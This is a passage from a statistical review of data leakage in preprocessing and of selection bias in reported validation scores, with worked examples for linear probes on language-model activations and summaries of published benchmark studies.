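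That average includes the forests, which scaling should leave almost unchanged. If they contributed zero, the average over the other two families would be −0.012 points, still negligible. A more serious limitation is that four of the eight datasets have a clean AUROC above 0.98, so a leak had little room to raise it. The benchmark could still detect other leaks. Adding at least 150 columns of noise to each dataset and then selecting features using the labels of all rows raised the AUROC by 1.93 points.

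The two papers are independent of each other, but both used only random splits, so their training and test rows came from the same distribution. Sharma's results are easier to check because Sharma supplies the scripts and the paired results, whereas Roth has not yet released the raw result files.

### Gene-expression data

Gene-expression studies are closer to probe studies in one respect, because they have far more features than rows. Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015), in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, tested normalisation on 12 such datasets, with 20 to 100 people in each and between 20,706 and 54,675 measurements per person. They compared cross-validation that normalises the whole dataset first with cross-validation that learns the normalisation from the training folds, and repeated each 300 times. Their measure is

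1 − (error with the step done on all rows) / (error with the step done inside each fold),

set to zero whenever the result would be negative. A value of 0.1 means that the leak hides a tenth of the error.

Across two normalisation methods, two classifiers and three numbers of folds, the measure's highest average over the datasets was 0.0064. At that value, a true cross-validation error of 20% would appear as 19.9%. Hornung and colleagues conclude that researchers can safely apply these normalisations before cross-validation. However, the measure counts negative values as zero, so it can't detect a leak that makes the classifier look worse.

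Principal component analysis (PCA) caused more bias. It replaces the original features with a few weighted combinations that capture most of their variation, and it uses no labels. On average across 20 datasets, computing the components from all rows understated a random forest's error by up to 11%, but it did not understate the error of a linear classifier with ten or more components. Some of these averages depend on a few datasets. One, measured with three folds, fell from 0.09 to below 0.01 without the three datasets whose error depended most on the number of folds. Components computed inside a fold also come from fewer rows and are therefore less accurate, which explains part of the apparent bias without any leakage.

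Selecting genes by their association with the labels had a much larger effect. On four datasets, using all rows to choose the best five genes lowered the reported error by about 60%, so a true error of 20% would appear as roughly 8%.

| Data | Rows per dataset | Features | Effect of pooled normalisation | Effect of selecting features with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,047 tabular datasets | median 1,901 | median 18 | AUROC +0.000 | see below |
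| 239 of these, cut down | 50 | as before | AUROC +0.005 | not in this comparison |
| Eight small datasets | 150 to 6,366 | 4 to 150 | AUROC −0.0001 | AUROC +0.019 |
| Gene expression | 20 to 100 (normalisation) | over 20,000 | error 0% to 0.6% lower | error 27% to 61% lower |

The range in the last cell covers selections from five genes up to half of all genes.

### The 5.8-point gap in a teaching example

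One published result seems to contradict all of this. In a scenario labelled S6, Baygin and colleagues describe 240 rows with 50 features, collected in four batches of 60. The feature means differ between batches, and the number of positives rises from 15 in the first batch to 45 in the last. They use ten-fold cross-validation to test a linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from both classes. It makes 28 errors (88.3% accuracy) with pooled scaling and 42 (82.5%) with scaling learned inside each fold.

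Baygin and colleagues chose how many rows of each class would be classified correctly and calculated these accuracies from those counts, without running a classifier. They call their scenarios "teaching constructions" and state that fixed confusion counts reproduce every value in the first seven. They also say that S6 illustrates a mechanism and does not predict the size of the effect. But S6 lists means and standard deviations across the ten folds, so a reader who skips the introduction to the scenarios could easily mistake it for an experiment.

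A real run would be very unlikely to show such a gap. If somebody draws n training rows at random from N rows in total, the difference between the training mean and the pooled mean of a feature has a standard deviation of

τ × √(1/n − 1/N),

where τ is the feature's own standard deviation. In ten-fold cross-validation on 240 rows, n is 216, and the formula gives 0.022τ. The same calculation applies to the classifier's score, which is a weighted sum of features. If the score is roughly normal and its threshold is near the middle, a shift of 0.022 standard deviations moves about two of the 240 rows across. Even that overstates the effect, because the researcher refits the classifier to the rescaled rows and its constant can absorb the shift. S6 has a net change of 14 rows.

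The batches don't make the example better evidence of leakage through pooled scaling. The folds are random except for class balancing, so each training set contains all four batches in nearly the same proportions as the full dataset. Pooled z-scoring subtracts the same mean from every batch and divides by the same standard deviation, so the gaps between batches stay the same relative to the feature's spread. Removing those gaps would require separate statistics for each batch, yet the paper describes the target of pooled scaling as an "artificially harmonized observed cohort".

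### What governs the size of the effect

The two sets of statistics can differ more when there are fewer rows. Under a random split with five-fold cross-validation, the formula gives a typical difference in the mean of 0.07τ for 50 rows and 0.011τ for 1,901 rows. This is consistent with the subsampled datasets, where the effect was visible at 50 rows and had almost disappeared by 500. Hornung and colleagues likewise found that the bias from most steps was much smaller in datasets with about 100 rows than in those with a few dozen.

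The number of features matters most when a step searches among them, because a larger search finds closer chance matches. Roth found that selecting features using all labels added 0.001 to the AUROC on 72 datasets with fewer features than rows. On 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten rows, it added 0.018, and up to 0.10 when there were about as many features as rows. PCA and the variance filter that Moscovich and Rosset studied also search for structure across features, though without labels. Z-scoring involves no search, because it treats each feature separately and keeps all of them.

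The clearest difference in the data is between transformations that use labels and those that don't. When converting categories to numbers, assigning each category an arbitrary whole number using all rows changed Roth's AUROC by 0.0006. Replacing each category with the average label of its rows, again using all rows, raised it by 0.021. This second method makes a test row's own label part of its input.

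Sharma isolated this mechanism by adding a random categorical feature unrelated to the labels. With about two rows per category, replacing each category with its average label raised the AUROC of logistic regression by 5.87 points. The increase fell to 0.61 points with 50 rows per category, because each test label then made up only about a fiftieth of the average. Scaling positives and negatives by separate statistics also uses the labels, so the near-zero results for ordinary pooled scaling don't show that it is safe.

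#### Shift between the partitions

The benchmarks say nothing about test data that differ systematically from the training data. Suppose that a feature has the same variance V in both partitions but its mean differs by d, and that a share q of all rows are test rows. The pooled variance is then

V + q(1 − q)d².

With V = 1 and q = 0.2, a shift of 3 raises the variance by 144%, compared with 16% for the shift of 1 in the previous section. Adding more rows doesn't reduce this increase, because it depends on the share of test rows, not their number.

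A small calculation shows how shared normalisation can change a score. A difference-of-means probe uses two independent features. In the training data, each feature has a mean of +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, so its total variance is 2. The test split has 200 of the 1,000 rows, and every value of the second feature there is higher by 3. The probe's threshold is halfway between the two classes' average training scores.

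With clean scaling, both features have equal weight. The shift pushes most negatives over the threshold, so accuracy on a balanced test split is 62%. Pooling leaves the first feature's variance at 2 and raises the second's to 3.44, so the second feature has only 58% of the weight of the first. Accuracy rises to 72%, but AUROC falls slightly, from 0.977 to 0.973, because the shift never affected the ranking and the probe now makes less use of an informative feature.

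The 72% score is a fair estimate of how this fitted probe would perform on more prompts with the same shift. It is misleading as evidence that the training method works under an unseen shift, which researchers usually build a shifted test split to measure. The example is deliberately severe, with a large shift in one of only two features, so it shows that pooled scaling can matter under shift but doesn't show that this is common.

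#### Outliers and the choice of scaler

Min-max scaling is much more sensitive than the z-score, because it scales each feature using only two values, the smallest and the largest. Apicella and colleagues use it as their main example of normalisation leakage. They point out that the problem disappears when the limits are known in advance, as with image pixels that always lie between 0 and 255.

Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 in 999 rows, and one test row has the value 100. Pooled min-max scaling squeezes the other 999 rows into the range from 0 to 0.1. For the same weight on the raw feature, a penalty on squared weights is then 100 times as large as under clean scaling, so a penalised probe may give the feature almost no weight. With z-scoring, the same outlier roughly doubles the variance and therefore the penalty.

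Even without unusual values, a random test split containing a fifth of the rows will hold the minimum or maximum of about 36% of the features. In the running example, that is nearly 1,500 of the 4,096 features in each layer. The leak affects many features, but the effect is usually small because most of these extremes will be close to the next value.

#### Small batches and early stopping

Hornung and colleagues accept preparing new data separately, using its own statistics, in some situations. They warn, however, that this can increase the error when the test set is small, because the statistics become noisy.

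The one-feature probe from the previous section shows the size of this noise. It mislabels 2.3% of prompts when it uses the training mean. When it uses each batch's own mean, and the batches are drawn at random from balanced traffic, the error is about 2.4% for batches of 200 prompts and about 3.8% for batches of 20. The error rises because a random batch often contains more of one class than the other. Unbalanced traffic adds a much larger increase.

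Leakage between the training and validation splits can also lower the score on a test split that was kept separate. Apicella and colleagues describe a researcher who scales the training and validation rows with statistics computed from both, then trains a neural network until its validation loss stops improving. The validation rows now resemble new data less closely than they should, so training may stop at the wrong point and the selected network may do worse on the test split. In that case, correcting the scaling would raise the reported score.

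### How far the results carry over to probes

None of these comparisons used language model activations, so any statement about the size of the effect in probes is an inference from other kinds of data.

The tabular results are a weak basis for conclusions about the example probe. The median dataset has about one feature per hundred rows, whereas the probe has nearly seven features per training row. Roth removed datasets with too many features before the analysis and calls the extension to text and images an open question. More importantly, most of the remaining datasets are probably close to the case where pooled scaling can't affect logistic regression, and the example probe is not.

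Roth attributes the near-zero effect to a bias that grows with the ratio of features to rows. This ratio is about 720 times as large in the running example as in the median dataset. Multiplying the measured effect by 720 would be a mistake, though, because the rule gives only an order of magnitude and the effect was too close to zero to scale up.

The gene-expression results have a more relevant shape, with up to 2,700 features per row, and they show almost no optimistic bias. Their weakness is that the main method is quantile normalisation, which gives every person's measurements the same overall distribution. It takes one shared list of values from other people, whereas a z-score needs a mean and standard deviation for every feature. A shared list may be far more stable than 4,096 pairs of statistics estimated from a few hundred prompts.

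For a random split, replacing statistics from the 600 training prompts with statistics from all 1,000 changes a typical feature's mean by roughly 0.026 standard deviations, according to the earlier formula. If the feature is normally distributed, its variance changes by about 4%, which changes the penalty on its raw weight by the same percentage. This is a small change, since researchers who tune a penalty commonly compare strengths that differ by a factor of two or ten. Features with extreme values would change more.

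Thousands of features need not make this worse. The predictions of a linear probe with a squared penalty depend on the prompts only through dot products of their scaled feature vectors. Each dot product is a sum with one term per feature. Under a random split, fitting the scaler on training and test prompts together raises some terms and lowers others, so the changes partly cancel. They cancel less when the features are strongly correlated. A change of several points in a probe's score would therefore be surprising when the split is random, there are hundreds of prompts and the scaler is a z-score.

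The same reasoning doesn't apply when the test split is normalised with its own statistics, or when it was built to differ from the training data, like the one Kramár and colleagues used, which included long-context attacks and jailbreaks. In a split built that way, the variances of the features that shift would all increase, so the changes would not cancel.

Measuring the effect on a particular probe takes little compute, since the researcher can refit it on stored activations with each set of normalisation statistics, but the result is harder to interpret. With 100 positive and 100 negative test prompts, a single changed prediction moves the accuracy by half a percentage point, and a change of 0.005 in the AUROC corresponds to 50 of the 10,000 positive-negative pairs. A single comparison can therefore rule out a large effect on that test split, but estimating a small one would take many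 splits or datasets.

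## Why the winning validation score is too high

Pooled scaling lets the test inputs, but not their labels, influence a probe. Choosing the candidate with the highest validation score uses the validation labels as well, which predictably raises the reported score, by as much as six percentage points in the running example, even with a random split and clean scaling.

### True performance plus noise

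The validation score of candidate i has two parts:

a_i = μ_i + Z_i.

Here μ_i is the candidate's true performance (its expected score on new data), and Z_i is noise that depends on which rows are in the validation split. For a candidate the researcher fixed in advance, the noise averages to zero over all possible validation splits.

A candidate can have the highest validation score because it is truly better, because its noise was favourable, or both. Picking the highest score therefore tends to select a candidate with favourable noise, so the winner's noise is positive on average. The selection bias is this average, E[Z_I], where I is the winner.

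If all candidates are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest noise Z_i, and the selection bias is E[max Z_i]. This can't be negative, because the largest noise is at least as large as any one candidate's noise, which averages zero. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality for models that share a validation set. If the candidates differ in quality, the winner's noise may be smaller than the largest noise, so the bias is largest when the candidates are equally good.

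### How large the excess can be

Suppose there are K candidates and each Z_i is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. (In this section σ is the size of the noise, not the squeezing function of logistic regression.) Then

E[max Z_i] ≤ σ√(2 ln K).

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof. For any positive number δ, the quantity exp(δ × max Z_i) equals one of the K terms exp(δZ_i), so it is at most their sum. Each term has the expected value exp(σ²δ²/2), so the sum has the expected value K exp(σ²δ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential. Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives

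E[max Z_i] ≤ (ln K)/δ + σ²δ/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K).

The proof requires each candidate's noise to average zero and to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, but the noise doesn't have to be independent across candidates. The zero-average condition rules out candidates fitted to the validation rows. The noise in an accuracy measured on n independent rows isn't exactly normal, but it meets the tail condition if σ is set to 1/(2√n), the largest standard error an accuracy can have.

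In the running example, a researcher scores 32 probes, one per layer, on 200 validation prompts. If every probe has a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard error of each score is 0.028. The bound allows an excess of up to 2.63 standard errors, but the expected maximum of 32 independent standard normal draws is about 2.07. The expected excess is therefore 2.07 × 0.028, or about 0.059, and the researcher reports an accuracy of about 0.86 for a probe that will get 0.80 on new prompts. The usual 95% interval around 0.86 runs from 0.81 to 0.91, which excludes the true value. The researcher would also name a best layer even though all the layers are equally good.

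With 2,000 validation prompts, the standard error falls to 0.0089 and the winner's score to about 0.82.

| Candidates, all with true accuracy 0.80 | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Bound √(2 ln K) | Excess with 200 rows | Excess with 2,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
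| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.064 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.092 | 0.029 |

The excess grows quickly over the first few candidates and slowly after that. Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates roughly doubles it. Like the standard error, it halves when the number of validation rows quadruples.

The normal approximation slightly overestimates how inflated the winning score is in small samples, because the average of a few right-or-wrong answers can't stray as far as a normal variable can. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) scored sets of language-model configurations and small classifiers on whole datasets, treated those scores as the truth, and repeatedly drew small evaluation samples. The winner's reported score exceeded the best candidate's true score by a median of 0.89 times the amount the normal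 approximation predicted. This ratio rose from 0.60 for the smallest samples to 0.96 for the largest.

Viakhirev and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the excess that holds for independent noise whatever the shape of its distribution. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ for every probe, the limit is σ√((K − 1)/2), or 0.111 for the 32 probes. This is almost twice the excess under normal noise, and the gap widens as K grows.

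### Correlated scores

The figure of 0.86 assumes that the 32 scores have independent noise, which is unlikely when all the probes label the same 200 prompts. An easy set of prompts raises every score, and probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes.

If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the noise splits into a common part and an individual part:

Z_i = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × E_i,

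where C and all the E_i are independent and each has standard deviation σ. The common part C adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the individual part produces selection bias, which therefore shrinks by the factor √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8 the factor is 0.45, so the expected excess falls from 0.059 to about 0.026 with 200 rows, and from 0.019 to about 0.008 with 2,000.

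The correlation reduces the bias but doesn't make the winner's score more precise. If the validation prompts happen to be easy, all 32 scores are too high, and comparing them with each other can't reveal the error.

Viakhirev and colleagues found a much smaller excess when they scored all candidates on the same questions. They compared eight configurations of one language model, which differed in sampling temperature, number of worked examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. On 64 shared questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 3.09 points. When they gave each configuration its own eight questions, the excess was 18.87 points. Each score was noisier with eight questions than with 64, and the errors no longer had a common part that would cancel when the configurations were compared.

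### Real superiority and noise

The winner's lead over another candidate on the validation split is the difference in their true performance plus the difference in their noise. Only the first carries over to new data. The table below illustrates this with just two probes. The researcher scores both on 200 validation prompts with independent noise and keeps the one with the higher score.

| True accuracies | Chance of choosing the better probe | True accuracy of the chosen probe, on average | Reported validation accuracy, on average | Selection bias |
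|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | neither is better | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 0.84 and 0.80 | 85% | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.009 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 99.8% | 0.900 | 0.900 | under 0.001 |

In the middle row, a researcher who picked a probe at random would get a true accuracy of 0.82 on average. Choosing by validation score raises this to 0.834, which is a real improvement. The reported accuracy is another 0.9 points higher, but that difference is noise, and a fresh test split would give 0.834 on average. It is therefore right to select a probe by its validation score but wrong to report that same score as its accuracy. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first separating these two uses of cross-validation, which he called "cross-validatory choice" and "cross-validatory assessment".

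The fresh score of 0.834 is slightly below the better probe's accuracy of 0.84 because the researcher sometimes picks the wrong probe. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that choosing a candidate on one part of the data and scoring it on another never overestimates the best candidate on average, and can underestimate it. That underestimate isn't a fault if the claim is about the chosen probe rather than the best one.

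Viakhirev and colleagues measured both parts. In the comparison on 64 shared questions, the chosen configuration's true accuracy was on average 0.44 points lower than that of the best configuration. Its reported score exceeded its true accuracy by 3.09 + 0.44 = 3.53 points, which is the selection bias as defined here.

The bias almost disappears in the last row of the table because the better probe nearly always wins, whatever the noise. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turn this into a general bound. The selection bias is at most

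σ√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, a measure of how strongly the choice depends on the noise. For K equally good candidates with independent noise, I equals ln K and the bound becomes σ√(2 ln K). If one candidate wins almost every time, I is close to zero. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, of which all but one had a true value of 0, the bias fell steadily as Russo and Zou raised the true value of the remaining one. If a researcher chooses without using the scores at all, for example by fixing the layer in advance, I is exactly zero and so is the bias.

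### Choices that act as candidates

A researcher who compares layers knows that this is a search. Other choices have the same effect if a different validation score could have changed them, even though few people would call them searches.

The layer, the token position and the pooling method (such as averaging the activations over all tokens) each change the probe's inputs, and the penalty strength changes the fit. Trying every combination of 32 layers, two pooling methods, five penalty strengths and three seeds gives 960 candidates. If all of them had a true accuracy of 0.80 and the noise in their scores were independent, the winner's expected score on 200 validation prompts would be about 0.89. If the noise had a correlation of 0.8 between candidates, the expected score would be about 0.84.

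Choosing the stopping epoch is another choice of this kind. If a researcher checks the validation score after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version of the model, each check adds a candidate. Consecutive versions are usually very similar, so their scores are highly correlated, and 50 checks add far less bias than 50 independent candidates would.

Choosing the decision threshold on the validation set also inflates the score when that score is accuracy. Sharma lists threshold tuning among the steps that can search over held-out labels. A useless probe that ranks 100 positive and 100 negative prompts at random has an expected accuracy of 0.50 if the threshold is fixed in advance. If the researcher tries every threshold on those 200 prompts and keeps the best, the expected accuracy rises to 0.54, while the AUROC stays the same.

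Unplanned decisions are harder to count. Russo and Zou describe an imaginary analyst, Bob, who has measurements of 2,000 genes and three possible measures of weight change. He plots the data, chooses one measure, discards the half of the genes with low activity, and reports the strongest correlation among the remaining 1,000. He calculated only 1,000 correlations, but he could have reported any of 6,000 if the plots had looked different. Some steps bias the result more than others, because a plot of overall averages reveals much less about the individual correlations than ranking them does.

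The same thing happens in probe research when a researcher probes the last token, finds the validation score disappointing, switches to averaging over tokens, and stops because the new score looks good. A paper that describes only the final configuration gives the impression that K was 1.

### Best seeds and best splits

A random seed can set a probe's starting weights, the order of its training rows, or the data split. Reporting the best score from several seeds is the same error as reporting the best score from several layers, because the winning score again has the most favourable noise of K draws.

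If the fitting procedure gives the same result for every seed, choosing the best seed cannot inflate the validation score. Roth found no inflation from choosing the best of up to 100 seeds for logistic regression, whose fit is deterministic. A linear probe trained to convergence on a fixed split should also show none, but a small neural network or a probe whose training stops early may show some.

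Some seeds do produce better classifiers. Viakhirev and colleagues trained one configuration with 16 seeds to recognise handwritten digits, and the true accuracies ranged over 2.4 points. They conclude that most, but not all, of the best seed's reported gain is bias. A researcher who wants to deploy one fitted probe can therefore reasonably choose a seed by validation score, if the reported number comes from other data. However, that number describes the chosen probe and will usually overstate what the method achieves with a single run.

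Choosing a lucky split is even less useful, because data is not split in deployment. Suppose a researcher divides the 1,000 prompts at random ten times, fits a new probe each time, and scores it on 200 test prompts. If all ten probes have a true accuracy of 0.80, the best of the ten test scores will average about 0.84. Every individual evaluation looks correct because each probe was scored on prompts it had never seen, but publishing the best score because it is the highest overstates the probe's accuracy.

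Averaging avoids this because it discards nothing. The average of K scores has the expected value

(μ_1 + … + μ_K)/K,

whether or not their noise is correlated. In the example, the average of the ten test scores is 0.80 in expectation. It is also less noisy than a single score, although not by the full factor of √10, because the ten test splits overlap. What the average estimates is the performance of the method over seeds or splits, the second quantity that Eve and colleagues define.

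### Over-fitting the selection criterion

The candidates so far were fixed before scoring, but many researchers use an optimiser that adjusts a model's settings step by step to improve its cross-validation score. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that this can make the chosen model worse, as well as making its score misleading.

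One experiment used 1,000 datasets of 64 rows each, drawn from a known distribution so that the true error of any model could be calculated. The classifier was kernel ridge regression, which can learn curved boundaries, with a separate tunable scale for every feature. An optimiser adjusted the settings to reduce the error in four-fold cross-validation. Averaged over the datasets, this error kept falling for all 100 steps. The true error fell at first but began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps, because the optimiser was by then fitting chance patterns in the 64 rows.

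More validation data reduces the problem. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot kept the training set fixed and chose the values of two settings separately on each of 100 validation sets. With 64 validation rows, the chosen values varied so much that some models were far too simple and others far too complex. With 256 rows, the chosen values were much closer to the true optimum.

They then tested whether this matters in practice on 13 benchmark datasets, some of them synthetic. One version of the classifier had a single scale for all features and the other had one scale per feature. The simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible one on only one, even though the flexible version is equivalent to the simple one when all its scales are equal and so could never do worse with perfect tuning. The largest gap was on a heart-disease dataset with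 170 training rows and 13 features, where the test error was 16.7% for the simple version and 22.8% for the flexible one. Yet the flexible version had the better tuning score there, a summed squared error of 37.0 against 42.6, so anybody choosing between the two by that score would have picked the worse classifier.

Cawley and Talbot also measured the effect on reported errors. They chose two settings once, using all the data, then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those settings and compared the result with repeating the choice inside each fold. Choosing in advance gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them. The largest difference was on a breast-cancer dataset, where the reported error was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. On a thyroid dataset it was 3.7% instead of 4.3%, which understates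 the error by an eighth.

These differences are small in absolute terms, but about as large as the typical difference between good classifiers. They can also change a ranking, because selection bias affects some methods more than others. Raschka's point that a bias shared by all candidates leaves their order intact therefore doesn't apply here. Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers whose average ranks over the 13 datasets were almost the same under clean evaluation, at 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then re-evaluated the first with a shortcut that was common at the time. They chose its settings on the first five splits of each dataset and used the median values for every split. Its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, and the difference became statistically significant.

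Only part of the shortcut's advantage came from reusing test rows. The advantage persisted on synthetic data where every training and test set was separate, because the median of five choices is more stable than a single choice. Even there, the reported error underestimated the error of a method that tunes on one training set.

### Tuned cross-validation on random data

Random data give the clearest measurement of selection bias because every classifier has a true error of 50%, so any apparent success is spurious. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated at least 1,000 random datasets for each classifier. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 per class, with 6,000 simulated gene measurements per sample that were unrelated to the class.

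One of their classifiers was shrunken centroids, which pulls both class averages towards the overall mean and then assigns each sample to the class with the nearer average. One parameter sets the strength of the pull. For each dataset, Varma and Simon tried values between 0.01 and 1 and kept the one with the lowest error in ten-fold cross-validation. They then used that value to train the classifier on all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new ones. The lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8%, while the error on the new samples averaged 50.0%. In 18.5% of the datasets, the lowest cross-validation error was below 30%, which many readers would take as good evidence of a real signal.

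The other classifier was a support vector machine with two tuned parameters. Its winning cross-validation error averaged 41.7%, while its true error was again 50.0%. The winning error fell below 30% on 38% of datasets according to the paper's abstract, but on 22.2% according to its table of results.

The choice of parameters was the only step that misused the held-out data. The support vector machine used only three features, and Varma and Simon selected them again for each training fold. Any optimism therefore came from picking the lowest of several error estimates, none of which was optimistic on its own.

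When they repeated the tuning of shrunken centroids inside every fold of an outer cross-validation, the optimism disappeared and the estimated error averaged 54.2%. They attribute the excess over 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but extra samples can't help when the features are random. A more likely reason is that holding out one sample leaves its class with 19 training samples and the other class with 20, which biases the classifier slightly towards the wrong class.

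### Whether a handful of candidates is harmless

Tuning even one hyperparameter can bias the winning validation score, though many researchers would see a risk only in much larger searches. One parameter with 20 possible values gives 20 candidates to choose from. In the shrunken-centroids experiment, tuning a single parameter lowered the reported error by 12 points. The support vector machine had two tuned parameters but a smaller bias, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

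The size of the bias is also consistent with the arithmetic above. An error of 50% on 40 samples has a standard error of about 7.9 points, so the excess of 12.2 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Choosing the best of ten independent candidates would produce a bias of that size. Cross-validation errors are somewhat noisier than this calculation assumes, so the number of effectively independent candidates may have been lower.

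A genuinely small number of candidates doesn't remove the problem either. Varma and Simon point out that if each of K equally good candidates has an even chance of scoring better than its true performance, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1/2)^K.

If several probes have the same true accuracy and their validation scores are independent, the chance that the highest score exceeds that accuracy is about 75% for two probes and 97% for five. With five probes, a true accuracy of 0.80 and 200 validation prompts, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by 3.3 points on average, enough to turn a tie with a competing method into an apparent win.

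The objection holds in some cases. Five penalty strengths for a probe on one layer may give nearly identical predictions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.95, the expected excess falls to 0.7 points with 200 prompts and 0.2 points with 2,000, and it falls further if one penalty is clearly the best. But a researcher can't tell that the excess is small from the number of candidates alone. It also depends on the number of prompts, the correlation between the candidates' scores, and the true differences between the candidates, and the researcher was comparing the candidates to find out those differences.

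## How large selection bias has been in practice

The formulas so far give the selection bias when the candidates' quality and the size of the noise are known. In practice, neither is known, so researchers have measured the bias directly, both in single searches and on benchmarks that whole fields have reused for years.

### Choosing on the test set across 2,047 datasets

Roth ran several selection experiments on the tabular datasets used in the scaling comparison. The main one used a pool of 19 configurations: nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees. The leaky procedure drew k of them at random, scored them on the test data and kept the best. The clean procedure picked one configuration at random.

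| Configurations compared (k) | Average change in AUROC | Datasets with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.002 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84% |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92% |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92% |

Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the AUROC by 0.045, and using test data to decide when to stop training raised it by 0.008.

Only part of the +0.040 is selection bias, because the clean procedure does not search for a good configuration. For the earlier pair of probes, with true accuracies of 0.84 and 0.80, Roth's design would give a leakage estimate of 0.023, of which only 0.009 is bias.

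In the first row of the table, k = 1, so there is nothing to choose and the two procedures should agree on average. Roth suggests that the difference of −0.021 is noise, but it is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the procedures must differ in some way other than selection. In a related experiment, which picked the best of several algorithms, the gain was 0.013 with 11 algorithms, with five, and with only one, so it can't come from choosing between algorithms.

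### How much of the gain is noise

Roth estimates that noise accounts for about 90% of the gain from picking the best of ten configurations at the median dataset size. This assumes that all seeds of an algorithm are equally good, so that the gain from picking the best of ten seeds is pure noise and can be used to estimate the noise in the gain from picking configurations.

| Rows | Gain from choosing configurations | Gain from choosing seeds | Second gain as a share of the first | Noise share according to Roth |
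|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 121% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 118% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 111% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 13% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 9% | 8% |

Both experiments had ten candidates, so the noise share should equal the ratio in the fourth column. At sizes up to 2,000 rows, this ratio is above 100%, which is impossible for a share. Roth's figures are roughly 0.8 times the ratios at most sizes, and the method as described doesn't explain why.

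The results from larger samples suggest that noise accounts for a much smaller share of the gain. At 10,000 rows, choosing configurations still adds 0.039, and Roth attributes 90% of that to real differences, such as random forests being better than logistic regression on these datasets. Real differences don't depend on the number of test rows, so they probably exist at 2,000 rows too. If they also add 0.035 there, noise accounts for only 0.018 of the 0.053, or about a third. This estimate is rough because the 10,000-row results come from 152 datasets and the 2,000-row results from 239, and the differences between configurations can change with less training data. The sample-size experiment also compared the best of several algorithms with a single algorithm, so Roth warns that its gains are not directly comparable with the +0.040.

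The seed effect drops from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, whereas noise proportional to 1/√n would fall only to 0.037. The set of datasets also changes between those two sizes, so the extra rows can't account for the whole drop.

### Two sizes for the same seed effect

In a second seed experiment, the best of ten seeds added 0.016 to the AUROC for random forests, compared with 0.045 in the first experiment, and the best of 100 added 0.026. Roth fits these results with the formula 0.0055 + 0.00455 × ln K, where K is the number of seeds, which would require almost 6,000 seeds for a gain of 0.045. Roth uses both figures without reconciling them. The seed in the first experiment may also have changed the data split, which would explain the larger figure, but this is a guess.

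Logistic regression showed no seed effect in the second experiment because its loss function is convex. With a penalty on squared weights, the loss has a single minimum, which an optimiser run to convergence finds whatever the seed. A random forest fits each tree to a random sample of the rows and considers random subsets of the features, so every seed produces a different model. The logistic regression result also implies that the seed did not change the folds in this experiment, since new folds would have changed the scores. That makes 0.016 the better estimate of the effect of choosing a seed when the split is fixed.

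Roth also shows that a researcher can search over metrics. Across 100 datasets, the choice among six standard metrics, including AUROC, accuracy and precision, changed in 31% of cases whether logistic regression or a random forest performed better.

### Choosing on validation data as the control

A model chosen on separate validation data is a better control than a random pick. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) used this control in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, with two image and three language benchmarks. For each of eight networks per benchmark, they drew 30 random splits and trained 30 versions of the network on each split, with random settings such as the learning rate and the initial seed. They then compared the test score of the version that did best on the test set with the test score of the version that did best on the validation set.

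If the validation and test splits are the same size and come from the same distribution, the version chosen on validation data and the version chosen on test data have the same true accuracy on average. The test score of the version chosen on validation data is unbiased, so the average gap between the two versions' test scores equals the selection bias.

| Benchmark | Examples available | Average gap for each network, in percentage points | Runs with no gap |
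|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (one-dimensional signals) | 4,000 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% |
| MRPC (sentence pairs) | 4,076 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% |

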